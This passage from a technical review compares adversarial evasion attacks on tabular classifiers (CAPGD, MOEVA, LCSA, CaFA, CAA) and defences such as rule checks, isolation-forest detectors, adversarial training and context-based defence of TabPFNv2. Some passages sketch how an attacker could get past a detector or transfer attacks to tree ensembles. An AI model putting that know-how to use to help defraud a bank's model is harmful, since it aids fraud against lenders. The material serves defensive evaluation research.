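At twice the threshold, x equals T and the factor is 0.1. Beyond the threshold, AURORA also adds a penalty to the distance for each invalid one-hot block.

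Silva and colleagues tested the tool on a CatBoost tree ensemble trained to detect network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They attacked 1,000 rows with methods that use only the model's outputs. In the corrected versions of the image attacks, the tool rounded integer features to whole numbers and restored valid categories after the attack finished.

| Attack | Changed predictions, original version | Changed predictions, corrected version | Time, corrected version |
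|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 s |
| Boundary attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 2 s |
| A2PM | not applicable | 89.2% | 0.17 s |

The original HopSkipJump put values of up to 247,739 into the connection-state columns, where only 0 and 1 are valid. Its distance of 147.22 exceeded the threshold of 4.03 by x = 143.19, so the discount factor is 4.03 / (20 × 141.18), or 0.0014. This reduced its score from 81.8% to 0.12%. Counting invalid rows as failures would have led to much the same conclusion.

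A2PM, which bases its changes on patterns in the data, was the fastest and most successful attack. But the attacks had no common distance limit, and two of AURORA's four developers also helped create A2PM. Simonetto et al. and Zhou et al. also found their own attacks the strongest, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

The discount and the strict rule can disagree completely about less extreme rows. Suppose an attack changes the prediction for 40 of 100 loan applications:

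| The 40 altered rows | AURORA | Invalid rows count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Half "car" and half "medical", close to the original | 40% | 0% |
| Feasible, at 1.5 times the threshold | 22% | 40%, if within ε |

The half-and-half purpose gets full credit because AURORA penalises invalid categories only beyond the threshold. The bank would reject all 40 of these applications, but it could receive the 40 feasible ones. AURORA also doesn't check relation constraints. Silva and colleagues leave that check to future work.

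The threshold is often generous too. With two categorical features it is at least 4, so an attack can switch both categories without a discount. If income is scaled by its range, even a rise from 48,000 to 200,000 adds only 0.76 to the distance. The threshold also depends on where each scale starts, because it uses the value of the median. Centring every numerical feature on its median would reduce T to 2C without changing any distances.

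A strict test is easier to interpret when an evaluator wants to know how many working attacks a method found. If distance also matters, the evaluator can report the number of feasible successes at each of several values of ε.

### Fixing the number of changed features as well

None of these comparisons limits the number of changed features. Simonetto and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues fix an ℓ2 limit, Zhou and colleagues add γ to a norm limit, and AURORA discounts distance. TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, measures the share of changed features only after the attack and can count an infeasible row as a success. The results therefore don't show which method would find the most valid examples if an applicant could falsify only two entries. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that researchers don't yet understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective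 under realistic constraints.

An experiment could combine sparsity limits, such as k = 1, 2, 3, 5 and no limit, with magnitude limits of ε = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Every attack would use the same networks, rows and rules, and one checker would reject any output that broke a rule or exceeded either limit. The experiment should also include tree ensembles, which the gradient attacks would target through a substitute network.

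The attacks would need some changes for a fair comparison under a sparsity limit. CAPGD could use the projection that enforces k and ε together, and MOEVA could count changed features beyond k as a constraint violation. CaFA could keep freezing features until at most k remained changed. A generator could propose a row, keep its k most useful changes and repair the result. Rejecting every row with too many changes would mostly penalise attacks not designed for this limit.

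For small k, the evaluator can also test separately how well an attack selects features and how well it selects their values. The loan applicant controls six entries: income, loan, term, open accounts, total accounts and purpose. With k = 2, there are only 21 possible sets, six single entries and 15 pairs. The evaluator could run each attack on every set and compare the results with those from the set the attack selects by default. If CAPGD succeeded when restricted to income and purpose but never selected that pair by default, its weakness would be in selecting features.

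To account for computing time, an evaluator could count successes after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, including the time spent training a generator. A success at one k and ε should also count at all larger values, since the row is still valid there. An attack that finds fewer successes as the limits loosen, as CAA and LCSA did, is missing examples.

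## Whether checks, detectors and robust training stop these attacks

Most of the models compared so far had no defences. A bank can reject applications that break its rules, send unusual ones to a reviewer, train its model on altered rows, or choose a type of model that seems harder to attack. Each of these defences stops some attacks that don't account for it, but an attacker who knows about it can often adapt.

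### Rejecting rows that break the rules

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues made a strong case for rule checks. They reported that up to 82% of ordinary adversarial examples broke a rule, and that enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy by up to 34%. They concluded that network and phishing data are naturally better protected than images. Both percentages are maximums, so other attacks or datasets will show a smaller benefit.

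A year earlier, Sheatsley and colleagues had nearly reached the opposite conclusion. Their adaptive version of JSMA obeyed the rules and still reached a 100% success rate for most of the inputs they tried. They also found universal perturbations that obey the rules. Each is a single set of changes that works on many different rows, so an attacker could prepare it once and reuse it across connections. These perturbations changed only about 4% of the features.

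The two results are compatible because the rules in the 2020 experiment were weak, and the 2021 experiment relied partly on PGD, whose many changes are hard to correct afterwards. A rule check therefore works well against attacks that ignore the rules, but less well against those that search for feasible rows, such as MOEVA.

More recent attacks still break many rules before any final correction. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of raw outputs that broke at least one written rule, averaged over five networks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5:

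| Data | PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 32.4% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 4.1% |
| Lending Club | 58.5% | 48.9% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Botnet | 72.1% | 65.7% | 69.2% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | 45.6% | 34.6% | 43.5% | 13.1% |

LCSA gets past most of the phishing rules without seeing them, because it learns from the data how features depend on each other. An attacker who has the rules can check each row before submitting it, so these figures overstate how many attacks a rule check would stop.

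The strictness of the check matters too. In the 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, every row that plain PGD produced for the loan and botnet data broke a rule, compared with 58.5% and 72.1% here. A looser tolerance for equations may explain the lower rates. A bank that accepts any instalment within 5 of the correct amount will let through rows that an exact check would reject.

### Adding rules of the defender's own

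A defender can also create new rules, which researchers call constraint augmentation. The bank adds a column that it computes from existing ones, and the model uses this column along with the rest. Suppose the new column is 1 if exactly one of these statements is true, and 0 otherwise:

- income is above 50,000
- the loan is above 10,000.

The applicant earns 48,000 and wants to borrow 12,000, so the column is 1. An attack that raises income to 58,000 makes both statements true, so the column should become 0. An attacker who doesn't know about the column leaves it at 1, and the check rejects the row.

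An attacker who knows the formula can recompute the column after each step, as CAPGD does with the instalment. This takes little work, but the column can still make the attack harder. It jumps between 0 and 1, so the gradient doesn't show when a small rise in income is about to change it. The jump may also move the model's score back towards refusal. A search such as MOEVA can handle jumps, although it may need more generations.

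The defence also depends on where the attacker makes the changes. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes credit-scoring systems in which customers control some features and the bank computes others internally. If the applicant only fills in a form, the bank's software always computes the new column correctly, so there is no broken rule to detect. The column then helps only by making the attacker's substitute model less accurate. It offers little protection against an attacker who can submit many forms and observe the decisions, because those decisions already include the column's effect.

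### Anomaly detectors

A row can satisfy every rule and still look unusual. An isolation forest, a common anomaly detector, splits the data at random values of random features until each row is on its own. Unusual rows take fewer splits to isolate, so the detector flags rows that need only a few.

Zhou and colleagues trained an isolation forest on benign data for each dataset and counted how many successful adversarial examples it flagged. The table gives their results for phishing addresses. The other columns, calculated from the average accuracies of the five networks, show the share of correctly classified addresses for which an attack fooled the network, with and without the detector.

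| Attack | Fools the network | Flagged by the detector | Fools the network and passes the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCSA | 89% | 19.4% | 72% |
| CaFA | 57% | 32.7% | 39% |
| CAPGD | 63% | 61.4% | 24% |
| MOEVA | 26% | 38.3% | 16% |

Without the detector, CAPGD fools the networks slightly more often than CaFA, but CaFA does better when the detector is used. This may be because CaFA is designed to change fewer features. MOEVA's figures are low partly because it performed unusually poorly in these experiments.

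On the loan data, the detector flagged 10.3% of LCSA's successful rows and 49.6% of CAPGD's. On the botnet data, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's and 70% to 99% of those from the other attacks.

These figures are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, the share of genuine rows that the detector flags. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which LCSA has altered 100. The detector catches about 10 of these. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 4,995 genuine applications, so about one alarm in 500 is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would be hardly more likely to flag an altered application than a genuine one. An evaluator should therefore report how many attacks the detector catches at several false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

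It would also help to know how often the detector flags unaltered phishing addresses. If "benign data" means only legitimate addresses, the detector may flag many phishing addresses even before they are altered, and an attack could then make an address look less unusual.

None of the attacks in this test tried to avoid the detector, so the flag rates are probably higher than they would be against an attacker who did. An attacker with a copy of the detector could produce 20 altered versions of a row and submit one that passes. MOEVA doesn't need a gradient, so it could include the anomaly score as a fourth objective.

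The outlier test by He and colleagues, which uses distances between latent codes, gave these rates for attacks on a plain neural network:

| Data | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 100% | 17.8% |
| Forest cover types | 100% | 36.1% |
| German Credit | 21.3% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Electricity prices | 0% | 3.0% |

The same test catches every PGD row in two datasets and almost none in two others. In those other two, the latent attack produces more outliers than PGD does. So a detector that works on one table may be useless on another, even against the same attack.

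If the codes are normally distributed, the test should wrongly flag about 5% of genuine rows at its 95% threshold. With the error in the published formula, it would flag hardly any, and a correctly set detector would catch more of the attacks.

Neither of these experiments involved human reviewers, nor did the tests of LowProFool or of Cartella and colleagues' custom norm. A direct test would mix altered applications with genuine ones, ask loan officers to flag the suspicious ones, and count the altered applications they miss and the genuine ones they flag.

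### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered rows with their correct labels to the training data. TabularBench measured its effect in 2024 on five datasets and five neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues trained each network with and without adversarial examples, on the original data alone or with one of six kinds of synthetic rows added. This gave 70 models per dataset, which they attacked with CAA. The table shows robust accuracy for the models trained without synthetic rows, first after standard training and then after adversarial training.

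| Network | Phishing | Lending Club | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 50.3% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

In Simonetto and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of the 25 settings across all five datasets, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. This contradicts their statement that it improves robustness in all cases. STG did much worse on the loan data because its accuracy without an attack had already fallen from 66.4% to 15.6%.

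TabNet's 91.8% on the phishing data may not mean much either. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses the benchmark's trained networks and reports the same figures for TabNet. It measures accuracy only on the class that an attacker wants to escape, so a model that labelled every address as phishing would score 100%, with or without an attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy without an attack was 99.5% on phishing, 98.4% on intensive care and 0% on loans. These extremes suggest that it mostly predicts a single class. To rule this out, an evaluator also needs the accuracy on the other class.

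With adversarial training, at least one kind of synthetic data gave better robustness than the original data alone in 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. The simplest method, Cutmix, was the best in seven of them. It builds a new row from half the features of one row and half the features of another from the same class. Its success is surprising because the mixed rows can break rules, for instance by combining one applicant's loan with another's instalment. On the phishing data, some models trained on synthetic rows without adversarial examples were more robust than adversarially trained models without synthetic rows.

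In the benchmark, the robustness of models with standard training to attacks that ignored the domain rules was unrelated to their robustness to attacks that followed them. Tests should therefore use attacks that follow the rules. A bank that compared models using plain PGD, which ignores the rules, could easily choose one that is more vulnerable to feasible attacks.

Simonetto and colleagues called all the malware models in their benchmark completely robust, but LCSA, a newer attack, later reduced the accuracy of undefended malware networks by a small amount, about 5 to 8 percentage points.

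### Training against one attack and testing with others

A model may learn to resist the attack used in its training and remain weak against others. Zhou and colleagues used LCSA for adversarial training and then tested the networks with several attacks. These are the average accuracies of the five networks:

| Data | No attack | LCSA | CAPGD | CaFA | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 91.5% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
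| Lending Club | 65.4% | 63.1% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Botnet | 95.4% | 95.0% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Intensive care | 74.1% | 72.7% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Malware | 93.8% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.3% |

Without this training, LCSA reduced average accuracy on the phishing data to 10.0%, so the improvement is large. But CAPGD, CaFA and MOEVA all lowered accuracy more than LCSA did in 23 of the 25 settings, and tied with it in the other two. An evaluator who tested only with LCSA, the attack used in training, would therefore overestimate the robustness of nearly every network.

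Even so, the largest drop in accuracy in any setting was 11.4 points, for TabNet on the intensive-care data under CaFA. These results look much better than those from 2024. On the phishing data, for example, the adversarially trained TabTransformer kept 84.2% accuracy under MOEVA in 2026, but only 56.7% under CAA in 2024.

Differences between the tests may explain part of this gap. In the 2026 experiments, MOEVA was unusually weak even against undefended networks. Those experiments also applied LCSA's likelihood limit, which a real attacker can ignore. Running CAA on the 2026 networks without the limit would show how much of the improvement is real.

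### Tree ensembles

The lack of a gradient doesn't protect a tree ensemble from rows designed for a substitute neural network. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the phishing data with TabNet as the substitute:

| Attack on TabNet | XGBoost's accuracy | LightGBM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| LCSA | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| MOEVA | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| CAPGD | 51.2% | 64.5% |
| CaFA | 58.7% | 61.9% |

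One proposed explanation for why LCSA transfers well is that it moves related features together, and decision trees often split on combinations of features. This is plausible, but MOEVA has no such mechanism and does almost as well against XGBoost.

MOEVA's result is also odd because its attack on TabNet left TabNet itself with 67.8% accuracy, yet the altered rows did far more damage to a model they weren't designed for. This may be because the transfer test included rows that had failed against TabNet for breaking a limit. If so, the table overstates the threat to the trees.

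*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives a lower estimate. Although CAA combines CAPGD and MOEVA, the phishing rows it generated against TabNet left XGBoost with 77.9% accuracy. Those generated against TabTransformer reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 46.6%, so the choice of substitute made a large difference.

On the loan data, rows designed to fool VIME reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, about the same as attacking XGBoost directly. They reduced a random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% for the direct attack. But rows designed to fool STG only reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 58.5%. An attacker who can't test several substitute models may therefore choose one that works poorly.

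### Tabular foundation models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL with contexts of up to 10,000 labelled rows. It assumes the strongest attacker, one who knows the weights and the entire context.

| Data | TabPFNv2, no attack / CAPGD / CAA | TabICL, no attack / CAPGD / CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 59.7% / 22.4% / 9.0% | 59.6% / 18.5% / 10.2% |
| Phishing | 97.1% / 47.6% / 25.2% | 96.7% / 82.9% / 20.2% |
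| Intensive care | 70.7% / 49.2% / 30.8% | 75.5% / 38.2% / 30.5% |

Both models are much less robust than the best specialised network, STG, but more robust than some others, such as RLN, whose accuracy on the loan data fell to zero. TabICL's phishing results also show that testing with a gradient attack alone can overstate robustness. CAPGD left the model with 82.9% accuracy, but the search attack reduced it to 20.2%.

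Keeping the context secret helps somewhat. TabPFNv2's accuracy on the loan data was 46.0% when the attacker had the same model but only a tenth of the context, and 9.2% when the attacker had all of it. On the intensive-care data, the difference was only about six percentage points.

Scholten's (2026) bachelor thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, gives further evidence that gradient attacks can miss weaknesses in TabPFN. Scholten used FGSM and PGD with a range of ℓ∞ limits. On a breast-cancer dataset, TabPFN withstood direct attacks much better than logistic regression and support vector machines. But rows designed to fool those simpler models also fooled TabPFN almost every time, so its apparent robustness came from the difficulty of using its gradient.

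The pattern did not hold consistently when Scholten repeated the transfer test on four more datasets. The results were much the same for spam, similar for sonar signals mainly at larger limits, and mixed for radar data. The attacks did not enforce domain rules and the tests covered only small numerical tables, so the results provide little evidence about loan applications.

### Defending a model through its context

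A foundation model can be made more robust without changing its weights. Adversarial in-context learning, a defence introduced in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, alters the labelled examples instead:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows selected for alteration in one part, using the other four as the context.
3. Put the altered rows back with their correct labels.
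4. Do the same for the other parts, then start again with a new split, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original row, so that changes don't accumulate beyond the limit of 0.3. The model then classifies new rows using a context that includes examples of successful attacks. The table compares this with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It shows TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA:

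| Defence | Lending Club | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning with CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Altered context, using CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Altered context, using CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |

Altering the context with CAA worked far better than fine-tuning and had little effect on accuracy without an attack. Altering it with CAPGD, a weaker attack, gave a much weaker defence. On the phishing data, the resulting model kept 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA. Fine-tuning with a gradient attack kept 31.8% under CAA, which contradicts the paper's claim that altering the context is better in all cases.

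The best adversarially trained networks remain more robust than either foundation model. TabTransformer kept 69.9% on the loan data and RLN kept 66.6% on the intensive-care data. But the context defence was more consistent because it didn't make either model collapse. All its results come from CAPGD and CAA, so it could do worse against other attacks, as the networks trained on LCSA did.

### Attacks on deployed systems

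Many attackers in these tests had the model's weights, and some also had its rules or context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses this setting to test the defences under difficult conditions, and states that it doesn't study real-world attacks. An outsider who applies to a bank has less information and fewer attempts, but doesn't have to stay within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so laboratory tests can underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

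There is much less evidence from systems in use. Cartella and colleagues' small test of a production fraud detector shows that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, but not how often they do. Ben-Tov and colleagues edited real phishing pages, but tested them on their own models.

Criminals who attack a bank don't publish their success rates, and the bank may not recognise a fraudulent application as an attack on its model. A bank could test its defences together by sending altered applications through its full process and recording whether the rule check, the detector, the model or a reviewer stopped each one.
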